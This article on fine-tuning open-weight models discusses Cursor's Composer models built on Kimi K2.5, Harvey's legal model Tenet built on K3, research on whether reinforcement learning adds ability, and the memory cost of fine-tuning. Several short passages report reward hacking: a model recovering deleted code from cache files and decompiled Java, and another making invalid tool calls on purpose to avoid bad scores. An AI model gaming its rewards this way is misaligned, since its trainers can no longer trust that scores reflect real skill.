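Cursor considered Kimi K2.5, Z.ai's GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, all open-weight models, as a base. It ignored their scores as coding agents, because reinforcement learning can change those drastically, and tested abilities that would be harder to add later. One test consisted of factual programming questions, which Cursor had written from cases where earlier Composer models needed to look something up. K2.5 answered 83.2% correctly, GLM-5 79.2% and DeepSeek 68.9%. DeepSeek did best on the other two tests, which measured how well a model could reconstruct a file after a long series of edits and how well it predicted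 Cursor's private code. Cursor chose K2.5 because its results were generally strong and it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

Cursor then continued K2.5's pretraining on a large collection of text, mostly code. It used passages of up to 32,000 tokens for most of this stage and up to 256,000 near the end, then finished with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. Because K2.5 had already been post-trained, this stage may have weakened some of its agentic skills, but Cursor was about to train those again.

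### Reinforcement learning in Cursor's own product

Cursor tried to make the reinforcement learning stage as similar as possible to real use. Each attempt ran on its own virtual machine, which could hold a full programming environment with a web browser. The model had the same harness and tools as the version customers would use. Cursor also ran a second copy of its production servers so that tools such as code search would behave normally during training.

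Some attempts take far longer than others, and if training paused for the slowest, most of the processors would sit idle. Cursor therefore trained asynchronously, with one set of machines producing attempts continuously while another turned finished attempts into updates. But the weights can then change during an attempt, so an update may be based on how an older version of the model behaved. Cursor limited this mismatch by sending out new weights after every step, even to machines that were mid-attempt. It sent only the changes, which compressed to a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion parameters.

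In a mixture-of-experts model, the machines that generate attempts and the machines that train on them may send the same token to different experts because they round numbers slightly differently. Training would then update experts that weren't used to generate that token. To reduce this mismatch, Cursor recorded which experts the generating machines used and generally had the trainer use the same ones.

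The rewards covered more than correct code. Cursor added rewards for coding style and clear communication, and penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It also penalised effort, using the formula

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))

where x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. If k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first three units of effort cost 2, but three more units after the first 99 cost only about 0.3. The model therefore learns to finish easy tasks quickly without giving up on hard ones. New habits still appeared during training. At one stage the model began writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, and Cursor occasionally added rewards to correct behaviour of this kind.

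Long tasks can involve more text than a model can take in at once, so Composer 2 summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. During training, Cursor applied each attempt's final reward to the summaries as well as the actions. If a summary omitted an important detail and the attempt failed, the update made such summaries less likely. Cursor found that training the summaries this way produced fewer errors than asking a model for them with a separate prompt, and used far fewer tokens.

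### What Composer 2 gained

Cursor tested the result on two public benchmarks and on CursorBench, which it built from its own engineers' work. CursorBench tasks are larger and vaguer than those in most public benchmarks. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 for two versions of the public benchmark SWE-bench, and the instructions are much shorter.

| Percentage of tasks completed | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
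|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot reports it | – | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Composer 2 in Cursor's harness | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

On CursorBench, Composer 2 also beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 58.2, and came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 63.9. Cursor wrote and ran this test, and trained Composer 2 in the same harness. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because its tasks come from private code. Cursor has a good reason to keep the tasks private, since this helps avoid contamination.

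The gain over the base shrinks as the tests become less like Cursor's own work. It is 25 points on CursorBench and 14 on Terminal-Bench, or 11 using Moonshot's figure for K2.5. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which mostly tests isolated bug fixes, Composer 2 scored nearly 9 points higher than K2.5 did in Cursor's harness, but less than 1 point higher than Moonshot's own result for K2.5. Much of the apparent improvement on that benchmark may come from K2.5 working badly in a harness it had not been trained in. Cursor's customers benefit either way, but Terminal-Bench is a better guide to how much the model improved at programming.

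### How the base became known

Cursor's launch announcement promised "frontier-level coding intelligence" and did not mention Moonshot. On 19 March 2026 a developer, Fynn, wrote on X that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL" and suggested that Cursor might at least have renamed the model's identifier. According to Dataconomy, Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, then confirmed that the company had started from an open-source base. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor, said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership through the hosting company Fireworks AI. Cursor's later technical report names the base, and Rush thanks the team behind it in *A technical report on Composer 2*.

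Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model went into the base. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that the rest went into Cursor's own training. Cursor has not published the totals. By the estimation method used for Marin's model, pretraining Kimi K2 alone took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. If that was a quarter of the total, Cursor added about 9 × 10²⁴, more than three times as much as Marin's largest run.

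However, the share of computation is a poor measure of who contributed what. It leaves out Moonshot's research, which by Lambert's estimate would outweigh the final run. Cursor also got K2.5's general abilities without risking a failed pretraining run. But Robinson was right that Composer 2 was much more than a renamed K2.5, as the Terminal-Bench results show.

### Composer 2.5

In May, Cursor released a second model trained from the same K2.5 checkpoint. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's share of the total computation for this model at 85%. If both percentages are right, Cursor used nearly twice as much computation for its own training as it had for Composer 2.

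Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to correct single mistakes, which training on the final reward does badly. Suppose the model calls a tool that does not exist, gets an error message and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The mistake hardly affects the final reward. Cursor's software goes back to that turn and inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools. With the hint, the model assigns a lower probability to the wrong tool and a higher one to a valid tool. Cursor then trains the model to match those probabilities without the hint, for that turn only.

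Composer had also begun to solve most of its training tasks, so Cursor needed harder ones. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. For one kind of task, an agent takes a working program with many tests and removes a feature without breaking the rest. The model must then rebuild the feature, and the tests for that feature grade the result.

Tasks made this way can have loopholes. In one task, the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the description of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. In both cases, the model could earn a reward without practising the skill Cursor wanted to teach. Cursor found these cases by using agents to monitor the model's attempts.

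Outside tests of Composer 2.5 suggest that the training worked. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis on an index of three coding benchmarks. Composer 2.5 scored 63 in Cursor's command-line program. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and GPT-5.5 scored 65, each in its own developer's program and at a high reasoning setting. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Opus. Composer beat the rival models when they ran in Cursor's program, which suggests that a model does best in the program it was trained with.

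### Tenet

Harvey's training tasks imitate requests from a law firm partner to a junior lawyer. According to Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview*, each task has an instruction of about 50 words, a folder of documents from an invented client matter, and a rubric. The folder mixes important documents with peripheral ones, and the legal issues are spread across several files. The model searches the folder, reads what it thinks is relevant, and writes a memo or a marked-up contract, sometimes taking more than 1,000 turns.

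Harvey used another language model as the judge because no program can test a legal memo the way it can test code. Each rubric breaks an expert's review into criteria that a document either meets or fails, such as stating a fact, reaching a conclusion or citing the right source. Tasks have 50 criteria on average. Harvey compared several possible judges with more expensive frontier models and chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

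The reward combined the share of criteria met, the number of underlying legal issues solved, and a bonus for a perfect document. If the model had a 10.8% chance of producing a perfect document on every task, about 40% of groups of eight attempts would contain none (0.892⁸ ≈ 0.40). With a reward only for perfect documents, every advantage in those groups would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from them. Rewarding partial success lets it learn from the better imperfect attempts.

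Unlike Cursor, Harvey adjusted the advantages for the spread of rewards in each group, using an algorithm called group-sequence policy optimisation. This adjustment can magnify tiny differences in reward, some of which will be noise when a language model is the judge. Harvey therefore had near-tied groups judged again. It also trained small adapters, as Raffel had proposed for community updates, whereas Cursor had changed all of K2.5's weights.

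Harvey used about 1,750 environments and 150 Nvidia B300 processors, and says the training took two months. But it announced Tenet on 20 August, only 24 days after Moonshot published K3's weights. Harvey may have had the weights early or counted preparatory work on other models, but it does not explain the discrepancy in its post.

### The all-pass rate

Harvey's main test is its own Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice. A model passes a task only if its work meets every criterion. Tenet completed 19.7% of the held-out tasks and K3 completed 10.8%, according to Fireworks AI, which trained Tenet with Harvey. Harvey reports a matching increase of 9 percentage points. On a related set of contract tasks, Tenet scored 11.3% and K3 9.3%.

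These low rates do not mean that most of the documents were bad. If a task has 20 independent criteria and a model meets each one 95% of the time, the chance that it meets them all is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

With 50 criteria, the chance falls to about 8%. In practice, criteria are not independent. A model that misunderstands a contract will fail several at once while making no mistakes on an easier task, so perfect documents are more common than the formula predicts. On *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a later version of the benchmark from the testing company Vals AI, K3 met 93.5% of the criteria and passed 12.9% of the tasks. If the criteria were independent, it would pass between 3% and 4% of tasks of average length.

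A strict score suits legal work, because one missed clause can make a memo worse than useless. It also makes small improvements look large. On the same version from Vals AI, Google's Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria, less than 3 points more than K3, but passed 27.1% of the tasks, more than twice K3's share. Tenet's near-doubling could therefore reflect an improvement of only a few points in the average document. Faulty criteria also matter more under a strict score, because a single criterion that no model can meet makes its task impossible to pass. Harvey later removed 17 such criteria.

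Tenet's lead over K3 comes to about 11 of the 120 tasks in the held-out set. The contract set has 50 tasks, so a 2-point lead there is a single task. The two LAB scores also came from different runs. Harvey ran Tenet's test itself, using a version of the public harness with an added tool for declaring a task finished, but took K3's score from Vals AI's leaderboard. Vals AI has since added the same tool, made several other improvements to the harness and dropped the faulty criteria. K3 scores only about 2 points higher on that version. Vals AI warns against comparing the versions directly, but the small increase suggests that the tool accounts for little of Tenet's lead.

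### Why K3 has another score

On its product site, Moonshot advertises a much higher result for K3, which it says passed 26.7% of the tasks in a test by Artificial Analysis (Kimi, 2026). That is more than Tenet passed in Harvey's test, but because the tests are different, the comparison doesn't show that Harvey's training made K3 worse.

Artificial Analysis was running its own version of LAB, and its *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) lists the differences from Harvey's. The Artificial Analysis version uses a harness that compresses earlier text when a model runs out of space, whereas Harvey's original harness ended the attempt in failure. It also replaces Harvey's specialised document tools with one general tool for running code, and its instructions are simpler. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only judge, whereas Vals AI, like Harvey, averages the verdicts of two judges from other companies. Artificial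 Analysis also requires exact filenames, which can only lower a score.

Nobody has published a test that separates these effects. Compressing earlier text probably helps on tasks of hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a different judge could easily change whether a document graded on 50 criteria passes. A fair comparison would run both models under the same rules, but there is no Tenet result equivalent to Artificial Analysis's result for K3.

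Later changes show how much the scoring rules matter. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, developed with Harvey, uses three judges and gives no credit for a document that contains a serious invented claim. In December 2026, OpenAI's Astra for Law led with 20.8%. K3 was not among the top fifteen entries, the lowest of which scored 6.4%.

### What carried over to other tasks

The held-out LAB tasks were new to Tenet but had the same structure as its training tasks, so benchmarks from other companies are a better test of whether it had learned something general. On Mercor's APEX Agents, which uses tasks written by practising lawyers, Tenet scored 74.0%, compared with K3's published score of 58.8%. But Harvey ran Tenet in its own harness, and reports in an appendix that the unmodified K3 scored 67.5% in that harness. The harness therefore accounts for 8.7 points of the 15.2-point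 difference, and the training for the other 6.5.

Tenet also outscored K3 on Crosby's Redline Bench, which simulates contract negotiations. It scored 55.5% in Crosby's standard harness, against 49.3% for K3. Two gains of about 6 points, in different harnesses, are decent evidence that Tenet became better at long legal tasks in general. The APEX result is slightly less independent than it looks because Mercor also helped Harvey build its training data, although Harvey says Tenet was never exposed to the benchmark.

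Tenet did not gain much legal knowledge. On the hard questions in PRBench, a test of professional reasoning in law and finance, it scored 36.8% and K3 scored 36.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fireworks AI reports no significant decline on several other knowledge tests. This is roughly what one would expect, since practice at searching a folder and checking citations makes a model better at those tasks but teaches it little about the law.

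Another of Harvey's experiments separates the effect of the harness from that of the training more clearly. The task was to review up to 80 million tokens of documents before a company merger, far more than a model can read at once. No existing model and harness that Harvey tested met more than 43.8% of the criteria. Harvey gave the open-weight model GLM-5.2 a harness that let it divide the documents among copies of itself, and it scored 46.1%. Harvey then trained GLM-5.2 on records of the model's most thorough attempts, and its score in the same harness rose to 60.1%. Before training, the model had delegated too little of the reading to its copies.

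### What the weights did not supply

Anybody could download K2.5 and K3, and the algorithms were public. Cursor and Harvey also needed tasks, reliable graders and a harness worth training in, and these are much harder to get.

Cursor's main advantage was its users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trained Composer 1.5 on its users' behaviour, a method unavailable to a competitor without customers. Cursor gave customers a version of the model, turned their reactions to its work into rewards, updated the weights, checked the new version on its benchmarks and released it. A full cycle took about five hours and used billions of tokens of customer activity. A controlled comparison found small improvements. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

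Training on user feedback also requires someone to check what the model is actually learning. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. Later, it began asking questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the rewards each time.

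Harvey used no customer data in training, understandably, since its customers are law firms with a duty of confidentiality. The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* reports that lawyers instead invented disputes and case files, then graded how models handled them. Some of these lawyers were on Harvey's staff, and others were hired through companies such as Mercor and Snorkel. Software generated part of the material, which experts then reviewed and corrected. If the 1,750 environments had the usual 50 criteria each, the rubrics contained nearly 90,000 judgements about what good legal work includes.

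Graders are easier to get for programming, because projects often come with tests that a company can reuse. In law, and probably in most other professions, a company has to pay people who know the work to define a good result. It would still have that expense if every laboratory published its weights, and most of it if they published their pretraining data too.

### What Cursor and Harvey shared

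Cursor offers Composer through its own product, and Harvey's announcement of Tenet includes no weights to download. Moonshot gains some publicity from both models and had a commercial partnership with Cursor, but neither Cursor nor Harvey has described sending improved weights back to Moonshot.

Cursor's technical report explains its methods in enough detail for a competitor to try them. Cursor and the company Colfax also wrote code that speeds up part of the training calculation for models whose attention layers have the same dimensions as DeepSeek's, and the maintainers of the public FlashAttention library merged it. Cursor contributed fast matrix-multiplication code to ThunderKittens, a Stanford project, but kept its additional training data and CursorBench private.

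Harvey released LAB as an open-source benchmark with public tasks but kept the test tasks private. Outsiders have already improved it. Vals AI found that the software hid tracked changes in Word documents, so the judges could not see what a model had inserted or deleted, and Harvey's project accepted the correction. The public tasks are also the most useful thing Harvey could give the developer of another base model. They have the same structure as the environments that trained Tenet, and Moonshot could use them to train K3's successor, whatever its architecture.

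## Whether fine-tuning adds ability or brings out what the base has

Harvey's training nearly doubled the share of legal tasks that K3 completed perfectly, but barely changed its score on a test of legal knowledge. K3 may already have been able to write a perfect memo on many of the extra tasks, just not often. In that case Harvey gained reliability, and Moonshot had set the limit on what Tenet could do when it trained K3. If the training instead created abilities that K3 lacked, a company like Harvey depends much less on whoever trains the base. (The base here is whatever model a developer starts from, including a post-trained one such as K3.)

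The answer differs for skills that the base model has but uses unreliably, for new combinations of those skills, and for knowledge that it lacks. Most research is about unreliable skills in mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

### Counting attempts

A score from one attempt per problem does not distinguish a model that never solves a problem from one that solves it occasionally. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

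pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After fine-tuning, it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. The average pass@k over the two problems is then:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Customers would prefer the fine-tuned model because they don't want to read a hundred draft memos to find a good one. The base model's 99% matters more to someone about to train it, because it means the model already has both skills and training can strengthen them. It also has some direct value in programming, where automatic tests can pick out a working attempt.

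In practice nobody knows p. Researchers make n attempts, count the c successes, and work out how many of the possible sets of k attempts contain at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, for example, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

### Skills that the base uses unreliably

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same pattern in real models. They compared open-weight models, mostly Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when allowed tens or hundreds.

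In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 others:

| Training steps | Practised problems: pass@1 | Practised problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

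The first 150 training steps produced most of the improvement on new problems and lowered the score at 256 attempts by less than a point. The next 300 steps mainly helped with problems the model had already practised, while the number of new problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell by about 36. A developer who looked only at first-attempt scores would still have seen a reason to keep training.

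Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's results. AIME competition answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had answered correctly. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. On AIME, they found one for 5 of 6, excluding an ambiguous case.

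Later studies of mathematics mostly agree that ordinary reinforcement learning does not extend what the model can solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families and found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points. A drop this small is better evidence that the range of solvable problems stays the same than that it shrinks.

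Cai and colleagues attribute the limit to groups in which every attempt fails, because the model learns nothing from them. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, about a third of groups of eight attempts will include at least one success. For a problem it solves once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups will include a success, so the model rarely learns from that problem.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* attributes most of the gain from short training runs to better formatting, and reports a modest real gain in reasoning after longer ones. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen base models do much worse with the official chat template, so their starting scores probably understate what they can do.

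### Random rewards

If training mostly brings out existing skills, it might work even with a poor reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewarded attempts by coin toss, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1. The random and wrong-answer rewards did little for Llama and Olmo models, or made them worse.

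The Qwen model often wrote Python code as part of its working, although it could not run the code. The share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. Before training, the model was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. If those two rates had stayed the same, writing code every time would have raised its score by about 11.5 points, so writing code more often explains at most about half of the gain.

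Surprisingly, rewards assigned by coin toss can push a model in a consistent direction. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 1.2 times the old value, a token with a probability of 2% cannot go above 2.4%, but a token at 90% can rise all the way to 100% because its limit is 108%. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, and over many random updates this can strengthen the model's existing habits.

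*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, describes two rival explanations for the gains from random rewards. One is contamination, meaning the models had already seen the test problems in training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. The gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which was too recent for the models to have seen. Ai2 tried to rule out contamination with its own training problems for Olmo 3. The other explanation is that a stronger model produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce by accident. The question remains open, according to the review, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

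*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the internals of Qwen models and argues that training switches them from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But it treats questions as leaked if the model's answers went from wrong to right, which assumes part of what it sets out to show.

Contamination cannot be the whole explanation, because in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on arithmetic problems they had generated themselves. They used checkpoints that Ai2 had saved while training Olmo 2. With checkpoints from early in pretraining, even correct rewards hardly helped. Later, only correct rewards worked. At the start of mid-training, when Ai2 adds selected data more closely related to particular tasks, random rewards began to produce large gains in some runs.

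Mao and colleagues compared a checkpoint from the end of pretraining with one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. They trained both on the same saved answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the earlier checkpoint had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. The later checkpoint's best run went from 13.5% to 80%, but the average is a fairer measure because nobody could tell which run had succeeded without an answer key. For the same reason, random rewards are useful for studying a model but aren't a sensible way to train one.

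The most useful result for a company choosing a base came from training with correct rewards. Two checkpoints scored 3.5% before training, but one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. Ai2's earlier training had made the second far easier to improve, but the initial scores didn't show this, so Cursor had good reason to look beyond agent benchmarks when it chose K2.5.

### New combinations of existing skills

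Some researchers think Yue and colleagues stopped training too soon. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports that ProRL, a 2025 paper, argued that prolonged reinforcement learning can make a model solve problems that its base model fails even with extensive sampling. Such claims are hard to check without the pretraining data, which may already have included the supposedly new method.

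Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining a small model themselves on invented symbol puzzles. For example, if the rules allow the model to replace "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", it can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The model had only 256 tokens to reach the final symbol, too few to write out every step of the harder puzzles. To solve those, it had to combine steps, for example by going straight from "bae" to "a". The pretraining data contained no such shortcuts.

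The reward depended on the final symbol and the format, not on whether each step was valid. The model first got better at single steps, then began to combine them. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved no problems in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved problems within 16.

The researchers then taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits one step at a time. It solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the token limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it had 16 attempts at each circuit and solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty. On 7 of 9 test circuits, it also correctly used a shortcut that training had never required.

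This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build a procedure that the starting model practically never uses. However, the token limit made the problems so hard, and the starting model might have solved many of them with more tokens. The trained model learned a faster way to do something it could already do in small steps. The shortcuts also depended on pretraining. When the pretraining data had about the same number of reduction steps but fewer long chains of them, the model was much worse at developing shortcuts.

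In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning did not teach models a reasoning method they lacked. Researchers first taught the models to reason forwards, backwards or both ways, then applied reinforcement learning. The model that knew both methods learned to choose the right one for each type of problem. The others extended their one method to longer problems but stopped improving at about 60% and 50% accuracy.

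Yue and colleagues had left agents for future work. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied them in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. A hundred test questions required two searches in order, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The trained model solved five of these that the base had failed in all 64 attempts, and failed one that the base had solved.

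Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded the model's abilities, but the numbers are too small to show it. A question that the base model solves 1% of the time has about a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts. On MATH-500 problems, which were not used in training, the trained model gained three and lost three, so changes of this size can easily happen by chance. They also found that training mostly shifted the model towards search strategies that the base model already used.

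*Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a much larger test. During reinforcement learning, Composer 2's average score and its best-of-K score, which counts the best of several attempts at each task, rose together on CursorBench and on other tasks that Cursor had held out. Cursor takes this as a sign that the model was learning to solve a wider range of problems, not just repeating its best solutions more often.

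How much this proves depends on K. In the example with two problems, the fine-tuned model led until the fourteenth attempt, so a rise at a small K would be compatible with what Yue and colleagues found. Repetition may also explain some of the difference. Cursor never used a task twice, whereas Yue's model went through its 2,000 problems about 29 times, over 450 steps of 128 problems each. Composer 2 is a good reason not to assume that the maths results apply generally. Someone would have to run K2.5 hundreds of times on the tasks that Composer 2 solves to find out whether Composer 2 can do things that K2.5 could not.

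### Knowledge that the base lacks

Reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach facts, because the model has to produce a fact by chance before a grader can reward it. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a company's part number, only about one in 125,000 groups of eight attempts would contain a correct answer. An agent can often look up a missing fact, but it still needs enough background knowledge to choose what to search for.

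Continued pretraining can add knowledge because the model learns from text that contains it. The KAIST researchers taught Olmo models invented facts this way, though the effect faded. Cursor reports that the same kind of training reliably improved its models' scores on knowledge tests.

Cursor also tested whether this stage helps the reinforcement learning that follows. It continued the pretraining of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, with three different amounts of computation. Each version then had the same short round of supervised fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning. Cursor measured the loss on its own code before the reinforcement learning began, and versions with a lower loss went on to earn higher rewards. (Researchers often report loss as perplexity, e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as if it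 were choosing between two equally likely tokens.)

The experiment tested only three versions of one model, but its result agrees with Mao and colleagues' work on Olmo. What a model learns from text affects how much reinforcement learning can improve it. A company with the weights, suitable data and enough computing power can therefore raise the limit set by the developer's original training. At least within one field, this counts against Scott Alexander's remark that people can use an open-weight model but not improve upon it.

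Another model can also supply what the base lacks. Yue and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions did better than the original at every number of attempts they tested. Cai and colleagues needed far fewer examples. In each of three rounds, they took 20 problems that the model rarely or never solved, trained it on a teacher model's solutions, then used reinforcement learning on problems chosen for their difficulty. Average pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base model's score. A company that does this depends partly on the teacher's developer, although the teacher can be another open-weight model, as K2.5 was for Inkling.

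### What fine-tuning makes a model forget

Training a model for one task changes weights that it also uses for others, so the training can damage skills nobody meant to change. It can also damage skills in the subject being trained, as when Yue's model lost solutions to new maths problems.

Zhai and colleagues compared how much a model forgot after supervised fine-tuning on expert examples and after reinforcement learning, using the same 200 practice questions for both. Neither method reduced the number of MATH-500 problems that the model could solve in 64 attempts. But on questions that needed two searches in order, the supervised fine-tuned model solved three that the base model had not and failed seven that the base had solved. The base tried an average of 40 different sequences of searches per question, compared with 15 after supervised fine-tuning and 45 after reinforcement learning.

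Of the ten questions that only one of the two fine-tuned versions solved, the reinforcement learning version solved nine and the supervised version one. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time, so this is stronger evidence than the comparison with the base. The result suggests that training a model to copy a narrow set of good examples can make it worse at the task they demonstrate.

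Large developers have trouble with forgetting too. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert writes that mixing mathematics, code and agentic tasks in one reinforcement learning run eventually improves some abilities while worsening others. Several laboratories now train specialist models and distil them into one, as Moonshot did for K3. In Nvidia's results for Nemotron 3 Ultra, Lambert and Timbers found that the combined model often still performed noticeably worse than its specialist teachers. Nvidia also found that teachers with very different training did not combine well.

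A company that sells a coding tool can accept losses in other skills that would matter in a general assistant. Cursor's published benchmarks for Composer 2 cover programming, so they do not show how well it kept K2.5's other skills. Tenet's scores on knowledge tests may have held steady partly because Harvey used adapters, which left K3's original weights unchanged. A company that uses adapters can also switch them off and use the original model for other tasks.

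## Who is able and allowed to fine-tune a frontier model

Harvey's choice of adapters also made Tenet much easier to train. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and for a model as large as K3 it takes so much memory that few organisations could do it on their own machines. Many more can afford to train adapters or rent the hardware, although the developer's licence may restrict what they do with the result.

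### Memory for full fine-tuning

K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. The download is slightly larger, partly because Moonshot stores everything outside the experts at 16 bits. A latest-generation accelerator, such as Nvidia's B300, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them can just about hold the model.

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. Each update changes a weight only slightly, and a 4-bit number is too coarse to record the change, so the training software works with more precise copies of the weights. It also stores a gradient for each weight, which gives the direction of the next change, and two running averages of past gradients. Adam, the most common optimiser, uses these averages to decide how much to change each weight.

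| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Working weight at 16 bits | 2 |
| Gradient at 16 bits | 2 |
| Precise copy of the weight at 32 bits | 4 |
| Two running averages at 32 bits | 8 |
| Total | 16 |

For K3 this comes to

2.8 × 10¹² × 16 ≈ 45 × 10¹² bytes

or 45 terabytes, which would fill about 156 accelerators of 288 gigabytes each. That leaves no room for activations, the intermediate values that the software needs to calculate the gradients.

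Engineers can reduce the figure of 16 bytes per parameter. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe how their company, Applied Compute, fine-tuned all of K3's weights. A full training checkpoint took about 28 terabytes, or 10 bytes per parameter. Storing the running averages at 16 bits saved 4 bytes per parameter, and leaving out the gradients, which a checkpoint doesn't need, saved the other 2.

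They also moved the precise weights and the averages into the host computers' ordinary memory. The 16-bit weights alone then need about 20 accelerators, and the activations also take up a lot of memory. With 100,000 tokens on each accelerator, a simple implementation of one function in K3's experts would have stored more than 100 gigabytes of intermediate values. Feng and Bertoncini rewrote the function to recalculate most of these values when needed, which saved about 90 gigabytes per accelerator. Together with a change that saved host memory, this reduced the number of accelerators needed for each copy of the model by about 40%.

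Reinforcement learning also needs a copy of the model to produce the attempts. Applied Compute could run a 4-bit copy efficiently on two B300 servers, while a 16-bit copy would have needed four. Saving the work meant writing 28 terabytes to a shared file system, which took 75 to 90 minutes until the engineers found a faster method.

Kimi K2.5 is smaller, but *Finetune Kimi K2.5 VL in NeMo Automodel*, a recipe for Nvidia's training software, still uses 256 H100 processors. The same estimate gives 16 terabytes of memory for a model with one trillion parameters, which would fill 200 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, so the recipe leaves some room for activations. At the $2 an hour that Ai2 paid, 256 H100s would cost about $12,000 a day. A well-funded start-up could pay that for several weeks, but few university groups could.

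### How an adapter saves memory

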